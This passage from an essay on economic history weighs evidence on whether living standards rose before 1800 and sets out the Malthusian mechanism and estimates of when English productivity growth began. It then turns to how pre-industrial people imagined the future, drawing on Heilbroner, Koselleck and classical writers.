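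In money terms, Morris and Lucas disagree less about the typical person than Morris's language suggests. Morris puts the consumption of a typical prehistoric forager at $1.10 a day in 1990 dollars and that of a typical ancient peasant at about $2, or roughly $400 and $730 a year. Lucas's range for every society before 1750 is about $480 to $970 a year in the same prices, so the peasant falls within it and the forager just below it. They disagree more about the richest societies, since Morris thinks that people in Athens in the fourth century BCE may have lived on $3 to $4 a day, well above Lucas's limit.

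### Efflorescences

Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, argues that many pre-industrial economies had spurts in which population, living standards, towns and technology all advanced together. His examples include medieval Europe, Golden Age Holland and Qing China. He calls it an error to describe pre-industrial economies as having only slow growth or none, interrupted by crises.

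Classical Greece is among the best cases of improvement before 1800. Morris estimates that energy capture around the Aegean rose from about 16,000 kilocalories per person a day between 1000 and 800 BCE to between 20,000 and 25,000 in the fourth century BCE, a growth rate of 0.05 to 0.1% a year. By then, Greek houses typically had 240 to 320 square metres under their roofs, and parts of Greece were more densely populated than they would be again until the twentieth century. Men still averaged only about 168 cm in height, the same as the Mesolithic skeletons in Clark's data.

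The evidence from wages is less certain. The historian Walter Scheidel calculates that an Athenian's daily pay bought about 22,400 kilocalories of wheat shortly before 400 BCE and at least 33,500 in the 320s, a rise of half. Clark's figures for about the same dates are 30 and 24 pounds of wheat, or about 45,000 and 36,000 kilocalories, a fall of a fifth. The two estimates roughly agree for the later date but differ by a factor of two for the earlier one, so it is hard to say whether Athenian workers were getting richer or poorer at the height of the boom.

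The evidence for Rome is abundant but indirect. Lo Cascio and Malanima write in *Ancient and Pre-Modern Economies* that opinion has changed since Moses Finley's time, and that historians now stress rising output, in total and per person, in classical Greece and Rome. Finley, the most influential ancient historian of the last century, had dismissed attempts to measure ancient growth as a "schoolboy version of Adam Smith". The evidence for rising output includes shipwrecks, animal bones and lead pollution from smelting found in bogs and ice. All three increase during the last centuries BCE, peak around the early empire and then decline.

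But the number of people around the Mediterranean roughly quadrupled between 1200 BCE and 150 CE, and more people would sink more ships and smelt more lead even if no one became richer. According to *Approaching the Roman Economy*, signs of population growth indicate a larger economy only if consumption per person did not fall enough to cancel it. Adjusting for population is also difficult because its size is uncertain. According to Jongman (2019), estimates for the empire at its peak range from 60 to 90 million, and almost no documents on Roman population numbers survive outside Egypt. Wilson (2014) says one graph of ancient GDP per person has "no evidential value whatsoever".

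Roman Italy probably had real growth per person. Morris estimates that the leading western region gained 55% over the thousand years before the year 1, and that average incomes across a wider area rose by less than 50% between 1000 BCE and 175 CE, with some of that gain lost by 1350. But Jongman finds that health in the Roman world moved in the opposite direction to population, wages and diet. Romans could apparently be sicker while eating better and earning more, perhaps because disease spread through the roads and ports used for trade.

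Song China (960–1279) had the most striking industry. The historian Robert Hartwell calculated from tax receipts that China produced 75,000 to 150,000 tons of iron in 1078, twelve times as much as in 850 and about two and a half times the output of England and Wales in 1640. Other historians have criticised his reading of the texts. Even his higher figure comes to only 1.5 kg per person in a population of about 100 million. China's population more than doubled between the early tenth century and 1200, while energy capture per person, on Morris's scores, rose by about 5% between 900 and 1200. The Song economy was huge and inventive, but most of its growth supported a larger population.

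The Dutch Republic, a later case, came closest to modern living conditions. By 1700 unskilled workers in Amsterdam earned about 30% more in real terms than in 1350, a gain of less than 0.1% a year. Wages there and in London were often at least double those in other large cities. Goldstone (2015), in *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?*, cautions against treating such wages as a measure of general income, because wages were far higher in London than in smaller English towns, where most of the early factories and mines were. Amsterdam may have been just as unrepresentative of the Netherlands.

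These episodes show that poverty was not uniform before 1800. But in those that historians can quantify, long-run growth per person was around 0.1% a year or less, and no episode turned into sustained modern growth. Goldstone himself says the West differed after 1800 because its growth rested on engines that ran on fossil fuels, science applied to production, and craftsmen and entrepreneurs who understood mechanics and experiment. He thinks this combination arose only in Britain and was unlikely to arise elsewhere.

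### The pace of technology

Technology has the longest record of lasting improvement. The oldest known stone blades, from Lomekwi in Kenya, date from 3.3 million years ago, and cut marks on bones from Ethiopia may be 100,000 years older. About 1.8 million years ago a larger-brained species, *Homo ergaster*, appeared in Africa. It needed 50 to 100% more food than *Homo habilis*, which it may have obtained by cooking. Morris notes that its other innovations, such as better tools, base camps and short sea crossings, are spread over a million years. Change that slow could simply reflect the biological evolution of the brain.

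Anthropologists try to find when human culture became cumulative. In a cumulative culture, people improve on what they have learned and pass the improvements on, until they can do things that no individual could have worked out alone. Chimpanzees learn from each other how to fish for ants with sticks, but any clever chimpanzee might work this out for itself.

The evidence for cumulative culture becomes persuasive around 300,000 years ago. Between 350,000 and 250,000 years ago, people in Europe learned to make fire at will, although some of their ancestors may have done so much earlier. Toolmakers also adopted the Levallois technique, shaping a block of stone so that a well-aimed blow would split off a flake of the form they wanted. Morris argues that this technique required patient teachers and generations of small refinements. The first people to use fire habitually and make these tools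 were not *Homo sapiens*.

Saving time on getting food may have helped people make these improvements. Kraft and colleagues (2021) compared the energy and time that great apes, hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers spend on it. They argue that human methods left people more time together in camp, where they could learn from one another.

Change remained extremely slow until about 50,000 years ago. Researchers once suspected that a genetic mutation changed the human brain around that time, and in the early 2000s they focused on FOXP2, a gene involved in speech. Geneticists later found that Neanderthals had the human version too, and saw no sign that natural selection had favoured it in our species around that date. Archaeologists also found signs that innovations had been accumulating slowly since at least 100,000 years ago. Most now think that people already had the mental capacity but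 were too few and too scattered to keep and spread new ideas.

After that, change sped up. By 45,000 years ago, Europeans had new tools and arts, and people in this period came to use bows, nets, spear-throwers, grinding stones and bone pipes. At Sungir in Russia, about 32,000 years ago, people buried their dead in costumes sewn with thousands of beads, along with mammoth tusks that had taken hundreds of hours to straighten. Morris told 80,000 Hours that a grave like this from 2000 BCE would be taken for that of a great chief. By 25,000 years ago, some Europeans lived more or less all year in villages of over a hundred people, dug wells and baked bread from ground seeds and acorns.

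Middle Eastern farmers domesticated cereals between about 9000 and 6000 BCE, which often doubled the calories they got for each calorie of work. Around 6300 BCE they learned to harness cattle to ploughs, which let a family farm two or three times as much land. People were writing by about 3300 BCE. The intervals between major inventions had shrunk from hundreds of thousands of years to a few thousand.

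Evidence of improvement before 1800 comes overwhelmingly from a late part of the human past. The change of pace 50,000 years ago came after about three-quarters of the 200,000 years had passed, and Morris's energy series covers only the last 8%.

### Which form of stasis survives

Tools, buildings, states and populations all changed enormously before 1800. Living conditions improved too, through better housing and more goods, and some of these improvements lasted through the collapse of empires. Clark's claim that the average person was no better off in 1800 than in 100,000 BC is therefore doubtful if it includes possessions and shelter.

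No one has been able to measure a lasting improvement in diet, health or length of life before 1800. Housing and goods did improve, but by only about 0.02% a year over the long run, or 1 to 2% in a lifetime. An Athenian in the fourth century BCE or a Dutch merchant in the seventeenth century CE might have seen more improvement than that, but a typical farmer would have found it very hard to tell the long-run trend from a run of good harvests.

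## How population growth absorbed gains in output, and how that ended

The usual explanation of why better tools and crops did not bring better diets or longer lives goes back to Malthus. He argued in 1798 that any gain in output would increase the population until each person had no more food than before. Economists call this the Malthusian mechanism.

### The mechanism

It works like this:

1. Someone invents a better plough, and a village grows more grain on the same fields.
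2. Each family has more to eat.
3. Better-fed people marry earlier, have more children and bury fewer of them, so births exceed deaths.
4. The population grows but the land does not. New families farm smaller plots or poorer soil, and each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before.
5. Food per person falls until births and deaths are equal again.

The village ends up with more people, who are about as well off as their ancestors were before the plough. After a plague, the survivors have more land each, so they are richer until their numbers recover.

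Malthus described two kinds of limit on population. "Preventive checks", such as late marriage and contraception, lower the birth rate, and "positive checks", such as disease, war and extreme poverty, raise the death rate. *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of Germany between 1730 and 1870, gives the standard equations, in which the birth rate rises and the death rate falls as wages rise, and population changes by the difference between the two rates.

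Income settles where the birth rate equals the death rate, and that can be above starvation level. If people marry late, or if disease kills many of them whatever they earn, births and deaths balance at a higher income. Clark uses this reasoning to explain why the men of Hawaii were tall.

Morris finds that over the millennia people came to have more goods but not better diets, perhaps because producing food takes far more land than making pots or furniture.

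### An equation for wages

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, use the mechanism to estimate when productivity started to grow in England. Productivity here means the output that people get from given amounts of land, labour and capital. In the simplest version of their model, an economy produces output from land *Z* and labour *L*, and employers pay workers what one more worker would add to output. The wage is then (1 − α)*A*(*Z*/*L*)<sup>α</sup>, where *A* is productivity. In logarithms, this becomes

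w = φ + a − αl

- *w* is the logarithm of the real daily wage.
- *a* is the logarithm of productivity.
- *l* is the logarithm of the amount of labour, which at first they assume to be proportional to population.
- α measures how crowding affects pay. If labour grows by 1%, the wage falls by about α percent.
- φ is a constant that includes the fixed amount of land.

Suppose α is 0.5 and a plague kills half the population. Then *l* falls by ln 2, or 0.693, and *w* rises by half of that, 0.347. Since e<sup>0.347</sup> is 1.41, the wage rises by about 41%. Total output falls by about 29%, but half as many people share it.

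Now suppose that nobody dies and an invention raises productivity by 10%. The wage rises by 10% at first. With α at 0.5, the population has to grow by 21% before the wage returns to its original level.

### England from 1250 to 1870

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate α from the effects of the Black Death, which struck England in 1348. Wages did not cause the plague, so a change in wages straight afterwards is probably an effect of the deaths. They compare the 1340s with the 1360s and leave out the 1350s because a law that landowners secured in 1351 capped wages at their pre-plague level. They get an α of 0.70, which means that halving the population raises wages by 62%. Builders' real wages rose by 161% between the 1270s and the 1440s, so either the population fell by much more than half or something else also pushed up the daily wage.

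Between 1250 and 1300 England's population grew and wages fell. By 1450 repeated plagues had cut the population by about half, and wages had risen a great deal. The population then recovered, and wages fell again. In 1630 England had about the same population and daily wage as in 1300.

If productivity had grown in the meantime, England could have paid a population of that size higher wages in 1630. After 1630, there were more people at any given wage than before. In the equation, only a shift in *a* can produce this. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore measure productivity by the changes in wages that population cannot explain. They estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600, grew by about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and grew by about 5% a decade, or only about 0.5% a year, from 1810 to 1860.

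The date of 1600 is uncertain. In the simplest version of the model, there is a 59% probability that growth began before 1640 and a 73% probability that it began before 1680. The more complex versions also favour 1600. The estimate of zero productivity growth before then has a margin of error of about 1% a decade either way, so it doesn't rule out very slow growth. World population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of around 0.4% a decade, which is well within that margin.

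The method also depends on employers paying workers roughly what they added to output, which is a strong assumption about medieval England. The estimates would not change if lords always underpaid by the same proportion, but if lords gradually lost their power to underpay, the resulting rise in wages would look like productivity growth. In this model, "productivity" also covers everything else that shifts wages for a given population, including laws, foreign trade and the exploitation of colonies.

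The population figures before 1540 come from patchy village and manor records that Clark compiled. Bouscasse and colleagues use only the trend in these records. Clark built his finished population series on assumptions about productivity, so using it to estimate productivity would be circular.

### The dispute over English growth

Clark's own productivity series suggests even less progress. He averages changes in wages, land rents and the return on capital, and finds that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. This is hard to believe, because England had steam engines and railways by 1850. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity was 95% higher in 1850 than in 1500, and Allen estimates that productivity in farming alone was 162% higher. Clark remarked that unless the swings in his series are errors, they imply "quite inexplicable fluctuations".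 Some were errors, including a false drop of about 22% between 1540 and 1550 caused by a mistake in the 2010 version.

Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Clark's Malthus delusion*, find much earlier growth than Clark does. They estimate that GDP per person grew by 0.17% a year from 1270 to 1700, enough to double it, and by 0.48% a year from 1700 to 1870. They build their figures from the output of farms, workshops and services, whereas Clark multiplies the daily wage by a constant 300 working days a year. They think the working year may have been as short as 165 days after the Black Death, when wages were high and people could afford time off, and over 300 days at the height of the Industrial Revolution. If so, Clark's method greatly exaggerates the incomes of late medieval workers and hides later growth.

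Clark had already disputed these output figures in *Growth or stagnation?* (2017), arguing that farm output cannot have quadrupled between 1270 and 1870, as they imply. One of his tests is whether the harvest of 1300 would have provided enough work for everyone. But his critics have the stronger argument about land. His higher estimate of medieval output requires at least 18 million acres of ploughed land in 1290, while Broadberry and colleagues propose 12.75 million. England had 13.8 million in 1871, when official surveys existed. Clark's figure would also require a third of a million more working animals, on pasture that over 10 million sheep already needed.

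Longer working years partly explain why Broadberry finds growth earlier than Bouscasse does. Working more days a year raises GDP per person even if people are no more productive. But in the estimates that Bouscasse and colleagues use, the working year in the early 1600s was only about as long as it had been before the plague, so extra work can't account for a lasting rise in income between 1270 and 1600. When they allow for days worked, growth still starts around 1600, though it is slightly faster afterwards. Using Broadberry's population figures also makes little difference.

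Evidence on jobs fits a start in the seventeenth century. According to Bouscasse and colleagues, *Puncturing the Malthus Delusion* by Wallis, Colson and Chilosi finds that the share of workers in farming was stable in the sixteenth century and began a long fall around 1600. Baptism registers suggest that only 43% of men worked in agriculture by about 1710.

Even in Broadberry's estimates, which show the earliest growth, English farm output grew at the same average rate as population between 1270 and 1870. Farm output per person therefore did not rise, which is a very Malthusian result. England grew richer because a smaller share of its people could grow the food and more could make other things.

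### How slowly population responded

The mechanism requires population to grow when incomes rise, but not at any particular rate. In England the response was very weak. In the main version of Bouscasse and colleagues' model, the 161% rise in wages after the 1270s added only about 3 percentage points a decade to population growth. In the version that allows for changes in the working year, a doubling of income adds about 6 points.

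The half-life is the time that population takes to recover half of what it lost in a plague, which is also the time that wages take to lose half of their gain. The estimate is 356 years in the main version and 115 years when the length of the working year can vary. Earlier studies of England also disagree, with Ronald Lee and Michael Anderson finding 107 years and Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills finding 431.

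The margin of error around the main estimate includes zero, so that version is consistent with population not responding to income at all. The version with a variable working year rules this out, but historians dispute how much the working year changed.

With half-lives this long, a family that became richer after a plague could pass most of the gain on to its grandchildren. The "iron law of wages", which holds that wages always return to a bare minimum, therefore poorly describes any one person's life, or even a century.

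Over much longer periods, the law fits the evidence better. Suppose that incomes double and nothing else changes. A thousand years later, people are only about 0.2% richer than before the doubling if the half-life is 115 years, and about 10% richer if it is 356 years. These half-lives come from a few centuries of English data, and other societies may have responded faster or more slowly. But even a slow response would erase a single gain over the thousands of years for which the evidence shows no lasting rise in diet or health.

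Repeated gains are different, because productivity can keep rising while population is still catching up. In the model, the level towards which the logarithm of the wage tends is

w̄ = μ/(αγ) + constant

where μ is the growth of productivity per decade and γ is the response of population growth to income. If μ is zero, only the constant is left, and it depends on things like hygiene, marriage customs and violence. With a variable working year, α before industry is 0.49 and γ is 0.09. Productivity growth of 3% a decade then doubles the wage in the long run, and 6% quadruples it. This is enough to produce efflorescences that last for centuries, although wages sink back slowly once productivity stops growing.

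By the same formula, if productivity grows by 0.4% a decade, the rate that world population figures imply for the late Middle Ages, wages end up only about 10% higher than they would with no productivity growth. So population growth kept pre-industrial people poor only because productivity grew so slowly that even a slow population response could absorb nearly all of the gain.

### Crowded countries and rich countries

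If the mechanism worked everywhere, technically advanced countries should have been more crowded than others but no richer. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, derive this prediction from a model in which parents choose how many children to raise. This answers Persson's complaint in *The Malthus delusion* that Clark compares people to animals and plants, although people make decisions about having children.

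In the model, adults spend a fixed share *s* of their income *y* on children, and each child costs an amount *c* to raise. (For simplicity, each child has one parent.) The number of surviving children per adult is therefore *sy*/*c*. The population is stable when this number is 1, which happens when

y = c/s

This expression does not include technology. If raising a child takes 20 sacks of grain and adults spend a fifth of their income on children, income settles at 100 sacks whether people farm with digging sticks or ploughs. Better technology only changes how many people the land can support at that income.

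Ashraf and Galor test the prediction with estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They measure how advanced a country was by how long its people had farmed, since early farmers had a head start in writing, metalworking and transport. Across 147 countries in 1500, population was about 1.1% denser where people had farmed for 1% longer, and about 0.6% denser where land was 1% more productive. The effects on income per person were about a tenth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

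A third factor might have caused both early farming and dense populations. Ashraf and Galor therefore use the number of wild plant and animal species in each region that prehistoric people could have domesticated. They argue that these species influenced when farming began but did not otherwise affect a country's population density thousands of years later. This method gives a larger estimate of the effect of a longer farming history on density, about 2.1%, but the sample shrinks to 96 countries.

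The population data, which come from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978, are a serious weakness. Guinnane (2023), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, objects that many of the atlas's figures are little more than guesses, and that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a country's population from their view of its economy. If they gave larger populations to countries they thought were advanced, the link between technology and population density is partly their own assumption. Ashraf and Galor had pointed out that the atlas's totals agree well with other estimates, but this does not show that the figures for single countries are right.

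The evidence on income is weaker still. It comes from Maddison, whose oldest figures are rough guesses within a narrow range. If the estimates hardly differ between countries, no statistical test can show that technology made some countries richer. Ashraf and Galor acknowledge the worry that Maddison might have filled gaps with Malthusian assumptions, but report that he denied it. Their results hold up under several checks, though they have too few income figures to repeat the test with wild species. Farming and good land very likely did support more people, and archaeology provides independent evidence for this. The finding that technology did not raise incomes adds little to the evidence from bones and wages.

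### How incomes escaped

England's escape began when productivity started to outrun population, but most workers saw little benefit for a long time. Real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, even though productivity was growing. Historians call this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 blamed capitalists for keeping the gains. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the weak wages to population growth. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, and each additional worker held down the pay of the rest. Allen also concludes that wages would not have stagnated without this population growth, though slow investment matters too in his model.

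People were working more days, so yearly incomes rose even when daily wages did not. This helps explain why population grew so fast despite responding so weakly to income. With actual wages and working days as inputs, Bouscasse and colleagues' model predicts most of the increase in population.

Next, land became less important. Before coal, nearly all energy came from land, as food for people, feed for animals and wood for fires. Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce the historian E. A. Wrigley's estimates of energy use in England and Wales, in petajoules a year:

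| Source | 1560 | 1700 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 6.9 | 84.0 | 408.7 | 1,689.1 |
| Everything else | 58.2 | 84.9 | 108.4 | 146.2 |
| Total | 65.1 | 168.9 | 517.1 | 1,835.3 |

By 1850 coal provided 92% of England's energy. The country could not have grown enough firewood and fodder to replace it. With steam engines, coal could also do work that had needed muscle, wind or water.

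In the full model, which includes capital such as buildings and machines, the exponent on land falls from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 in 1860. The earlier value is consistent with the 0.70 from the Black Death, because a growing workforce also attracts more capital, which offsets some of the crowding. A 10% rise in population lowers wages by about 6.5% with the earlier value and about 4% with the later one.

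This change affects how much growth is left for productivity to explain:

| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and land less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

*Productivity growth per decade, from Bouscasse and colleagues*

The last version attributes much of the growth to the move away from land, which the other two count as productivity, so the 5% does not mean that the Industrial Revolution was a minor event. The model also assumes that the importance of land stayed constant until 1760. But coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, mostly as heat, before there were useful steam engines. If coal had begun to free the economy from land before 1760, some of the growth that the model counts as productivity after 1600 may really be the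 start of the move away from land.

Finally, in the late nineteenth century, higher incomes began to go with fewer children rather than more. In England, women had nearly five children on average in the 1870s and about two in the 1930s. One common explanation is that education became more valuable, so parents preferred to have fewer children and spend more on each. Another is that wives gained more say in how many children to have.

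Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that wages would have risen even without this fall in births. With land as unimportant as it was in 1860 and productivity growing by 6% a decade, wages would eventually have reached 18 times the level they would have settled at with no productivity growth. But getting there would have taken many centuries. In 1860 the wage the economy was moving towards was more than five times the actual wage, and the half-life of the adjustment had lengthened to 240 years. At that speed, wages would have risen by only about half over the next hundred years. They actually rose much faster, so smaller families, faster productivity growth or both must also have contributed.

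### Why growth began

Scholars disagree about why all this happened. Allen argues that Britain had unusually high wages and cheap coal, which made it profitable to invent machines that saved labour and burned fuel, such as the spinning jenny and the steam engine. Mokyr stresses culture, especially the spreading belief that people could improve their condition through science and reason. In Oded Galor's theory, a growing population gradually sped up invention until education became valuable enough that parents had fewer children and taught them more. Douglass North and Barry Weingast credit the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which limited the Crown's power and, in their view, made property secure.

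The timing is evidence against the Glorious Revolution of 1688 as the start of growth, though the revolution may have helped to sustain it. In the simple version of the model, productivity grew by 3.2% a decade from 1600 to 1640, by 4.2% from 1640 to 1680 and by 4.5% from 1680 to 1810, with no jump after the revolution. Allen's theory relies on earlier growth to explain why British wages were already high, so it is better at explaining why growth continued and relied on coal and machines than why it began. Mokyr's account fits a start around 1600 reasonably well, but cultural change is hard to date exactly. Galor's theory has the advantage of explaining the fall in births as well as the rise in output, but it does not fit France well, because French birth rates began to fall about a century before English ones although France industrialised later.

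Many other things changed in England in the decades around 1600. Henry VIII had seized and sold the monasteries' land, printing had made books cheap, and more people could read. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, probably because of foreign trade. Bouscasse and colleagues regard all of these as plausible causes, but their estimates can't separate the effects.

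## What people expected of the future before the Industrial Revolution

Productivity in England probably began its long rise around 1600, but someone born there at that time had almost no chance of noticing it. The second step of the argument is that people in this position expected the future to resemble the past. Heilbroner's *Visions of the Future* (1996) develops this claim into a history of ideas about the future since prehistory. Much, but not all, of the written record supports his account.

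### Three views of the future

Heilbroner divides the human past into three periods. In the "Distant Past", which lasted until the nation-states of seventeenth-century Europe, nobody expected material progress for the mass of people. In "Yesterday", from about 1700 to 1950, capitalism, science and democratic ideas led people to expect that the future would be at least somewhat better. In "Today", these forces still drive change, but people have become anxious about where they lead. He attributes this anxiety partly to Hiroshima, Chernobyl and economic stagnation in the West.

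The dates are approximate. In Times Higher Education's *Peeping over the parapets* (1996), Anthony Arblaster reads the book as ending the Distant Past around 1750, and later outside the developed world, and as starting Today somewhere between 1945 and 1989. The start of Today is harder to defend, because the First World War and the Depression had already given educated people reasons to doubt progress. Today also fits poorly with the idea that expectations simply follow living conditions, since world income per person grew faster after 1950 than ever before, yet on this account people became more fearful.

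The strong version of the thesis is that people had no notion of a future materially different from the present, which Heilbroner calls "expectations of changelessness". The weak version is that they expected no material improvement for the great majority. Someone who expected a plague, an invasion or the Last Judgement is a counterexample only to the strong version.

### Expectation and experience

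To explain why expectations stayed low and then rose, the German historian Reinhart Koselleck (2004), in *Futures Past*, a translation of a 1979 book, distinguishes the "space of experience" from the "horizon of expectation". The first is everything people remember or have learned from others about the past, and the second is everything they hope, fear or predict. People cannot derive all their expectations from experience, but they would be foolish to ignore it.

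Two hundred years ago, peasants made up as much as 80% of the population in many parts of Europe. Their year depended on the weather, and they learned their skills from their parents. New tools spread so slowly that nobody had to abandon what they already knew. In the towns, guild rules had a similar effect on craftsmen. According to Koselleck, these peasants and craftsmen based their expectations entirely on the experience of their predecessors. He admits that this is oversimplified, and he allows for exceptions among rulers, scholars and inventors, whose experience changed within a generation.

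Then, most clearly in the late eighteenth century, people began to expect a future that nothing in the past could have led them to expect. The publisher Friedrich Perthes remarked that grandfathers, fathers and grandsons living at the same time belonged to the incompatible worlds of 1750, 1789 and 1815. The French poet and politician Alphonse de Lamartine wrote in 1851 that he had lived under eight systems of rule and ten governments since 1790.

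Perthes and Lamartine were talking about politics rather than wages or diets. The French Revolution seems to have done at least as much as the steam engine to convince educated Europeans that the future would be different. It also came before most Europeans' living conditions improved, so better food and longer lives cannot fully explain the new expectations.

Historians also disagree about how sharp the change was. Koselleck called the transitional decades the *Sattelzeit*, or "saddle period". Angster, in *‘Sattelzeit’*, argues that the term does not define a meaningful epoch. In her view, West German historians of the 1970s turned Koselleck's tool for studying concepts into a starting point for the history of society, which helped them contrast a modern West with a non-modern "other". Much the same objection applies to Heilbroner's division at 1700, which puts Stone Age foragers and Renaissance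 bankers in one category.

### How visible slow growth was

Maddison's estimates imply that income grew by 0.02% a year before 1800. At that rate it rises by only 1.2% in 60 years, too little to notice amid the changes from good harvests to bad. Wrigley (2003) points out that in a bad year the few people with surplus grain to sell might do well, but nearly everyone else suffered.

A rough calculation shows how long someone would have needed to detect the trend. Suppose a village kept perfect records of income, and that income in a typical year was about 10% above or below its trend, purely by chance. After *n* years, the margin of error (one standard error) on the estimated growth rate is approximately

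σ√(12/n³)

where σ is the size of the yearly swings, here 0.10. A trend starts to stand out from chance when it is about twice this margin.

| Growth per year | Rise over 60 years | Years of records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1.2% | about 230 |
| 0.1% | 6% | about 80 |
| 0.3% | 20% | about 40 |
| 2% | 228% | about 11 |

*Illustrative calculation with yearly swings of 10%*

The growth rate in the second row is roughly that of the best pre-industrial booms, so an observant Athenian or Dutchman might just have noticed growth by the end of a long life. In practice it would have taken longer, because wars and plagues affected incomes for decades and nobody kept records of incomes.

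Many people did see large changes in living conditions, both for better and for worse. English wages, for example, rose steeply after the Black Death and fell again as the population recovered. Builders in 1440 had good reason to think life had improved since their great-grandfathers' day, and those in 1600 to think it had got worse, but neither group could have guessed from this that a lasting rise would come.

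The calculation applies only to average income. A new clock or printing press is easy to notice even if it makes no measurable difference to what most people eat. People could therefore believe that knowledge and crafts were advancing without expecting ordinary people to become richer.

### More of the same, cycles and decline

The biblical book of Ecclesiastes contains the most familiar statement that nothing changes, "there is no new thing under the sun". But it also tells readers not to ask why the past was better than the present. That advice would have been pointless if nobody asked, so at least some of its first readers probably thought life had got worse.

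Early in the sixteenth century, Niccolò Machiavelli advised anyone who wanted to foresee the future to consult the past, a passage that Heilbroner uses as evidence (Nick Montfort, *The Questionable History of the Future*, The Paris Review). Machiavelli reasoned that people have always had the same passions, so their actions lead to the same results. Koselleck adds that this made forecasting fairly simple, since a forecaster only had to find a similar case in the past. Even in the eighteenth century, David Hume asked whether the British government was heading for absolute monarchy or a republic, both forms that Aristotle would have recognised.

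Machiavelli's remark fits Heilbroner's thesis less well than it seems to, because Machiavelli was writing about politics, where he expected plots, wars and the fall of governments. Someone can believe that human nature is constant and still expect a great deal of upheaval, and the belief implies nothing about whether material living conditions will change.

Other writers thought history had a direction, usually downwards. The Greek poet Hesiod, around 700 BCE, placed his generation in the race of iron, the last and worst in a series of races. Plato and Aristotle described societies as growing from families into city-states, which would not last. In the fourteenth century, the North African historian Ibn Khaldun thought a typical dynasty lasted about three generations before luxury and weakness brought it down. Montfort calls a cyclical view static in the long term, which seems right, but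 people who believed in cycles could still expect their children to live through a rise or a fall.

Christianity made it harder to believe that history repeats in endless cycles. Augustine held that Christ's life and resurrection happened only once, so history had to be linear. But he had spiritual improvement in mind, and did not expect living conditions on earth to get steadily better.

### The end of the world

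Many Christians expected the Last Days, a far bigger change than any economist has predicted. Koselleck argues that this belief nevertheless helped to keep everyday expectations fixed until about the middle of the seventeenth century. People's hopes for something beyond their experience were about the next world, so they could still expect next year's farming to be like last year's.

Failed prophecies did little to weaken the belief. People could postpone the date, or even take the failure as a sign that the next prophecy was more likely to come true. Several generations might pass between failures, so few people lived through enough of them to become sceptical.

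In *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), the historian Norman Cohn described movements, often among the uprooted poor of medieval Europe, that expected a sudden and miraculous salvation on earth. In Bohemia, radical Taborites predicted that God would destroy all but a handful of towns in February 1420. In 1534, Anabaptists took over the German city of Münster, abolished private ownership of money and waited for the world to end at Easter.

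Some of these hopes were material. Papias, a second-century bishop, passed on a prophecy that in the coming kingdom each vine would have 10,000 shoots and wheat would be just as abundant. People who believed this expected ordinary believers to become better off. This contradicts both Koselleck's claim that people directed hopes beyond their experience only to the hereafter and even the weak version of Heilbroner's thesis.

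But these believers expected God to bring plenty all at once, when ordinary history ended, rather than through economic growth. It is also hard to tell how many people joined these movements or how literally they took the prophecies, because hostile clergy wrote many of the surviving accounts. Most Christians who accepted that the world would end must still have sown their fields for the following year.

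### Ancient and medieval hopes for knowledge

Some writers did expect knowledge to keep growing. In his *Natural Questions*, written in the first century CE, the Roman philosopher Seneca predicted that later generations would understand comets and be amazed that his own had not known such obvious things. But in the same work he predicted that a flood would destroy humanity and the world would then start again, and he did not suggest that astronomy would make farmers richer.

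The English friar Roger Bacon came closer to forecasting technology. In the thirteenth century he wrote about ships that one man could steer without rowers, carriages that moved without animals and machines in which a person could fly. However, he thought people had already built most of these in antiquity, though he admitted he had never seen a flying machine. He did not clearly present them as inventions of the future. He also worried that Antichrist would use such devices, so he wanted Christians to master them first.

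Scholars disagree about how much such evidence shows. In *The Idea of Progress in Classical Antiquity*, Edelstein (1967) argues that the Greeks and Romans believed in progress, which he defines as a tendency to pass through stages of development, in past, present and future, with the later stages generally better. He had completed only four of eight planned chapters when he died in 1965, and those four cover the period from the early philosopher Xenophanes to the start of the Augustan age. A review in a philosophy journal, *The Idea of Progress in Classical Antiquity* (1968), interprets the book as showing that the usual contrast between cyclical pagan time and linear Christian time is too simple.

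A much harsher reviewer, in The New York Review of Books, accused Edelstein of confusing progress in some branches of knowledge with general material improvement. Ancient thinkers did know that their ancestors had lived more simply. One theory, which the classicist Thomas Cole traced to the philosopher Democritus in the fifth century BCE, starts with wandering food-gatherers who lack fire and clothing. They learn to store food and build houses, then to work metals, and only at the end do they develop astronomy, music and writing. But the theory described how people had reached the present, and according to the reviewer it did not predict further material progress. The reviewer added that the followers of Socrates regarded technology as a completed stage leading up to the search for virtue.

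The reviewer makes the stronger case about living conditions, but Edelstein's evidence shows that some ancient people could imagine future generations knowing more than they did.

The classicist E. R. Dodds took a middle position in his essay *The Ancient Concept of Progress*. He thought that educated Greeks widely accepted the idea of progress only for a limited time in the fifth century BCE, and that the clearest statements of it after that came from scientists and writers on science. He also thought that people generally expected progress when they were experiencing it. The expectation was common when Greek culture was advancing in many areas, shrank to a few specialists when only the sciences were advancing, and faded in the late Roman Empire.

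The Greeks of the fifth century BCE lived through one of the fastest pre-industrial booms, and some of them seem to have noticed it. This supports Koselleck's idea that expectations come from experience, but it undermines his and Heilbroner's picture of a long, uniform period before the modern age.

### No change and no improvement

Before the seventeenth century, hardly any writer whose work survives predicted that human effort would make most people steadily richer. People seem generally not to have expected material improvement of any kind, though the believers Cohn describes did. They did expect other changes, including new dynasties, moral decline, better astronomy and the end of the world.

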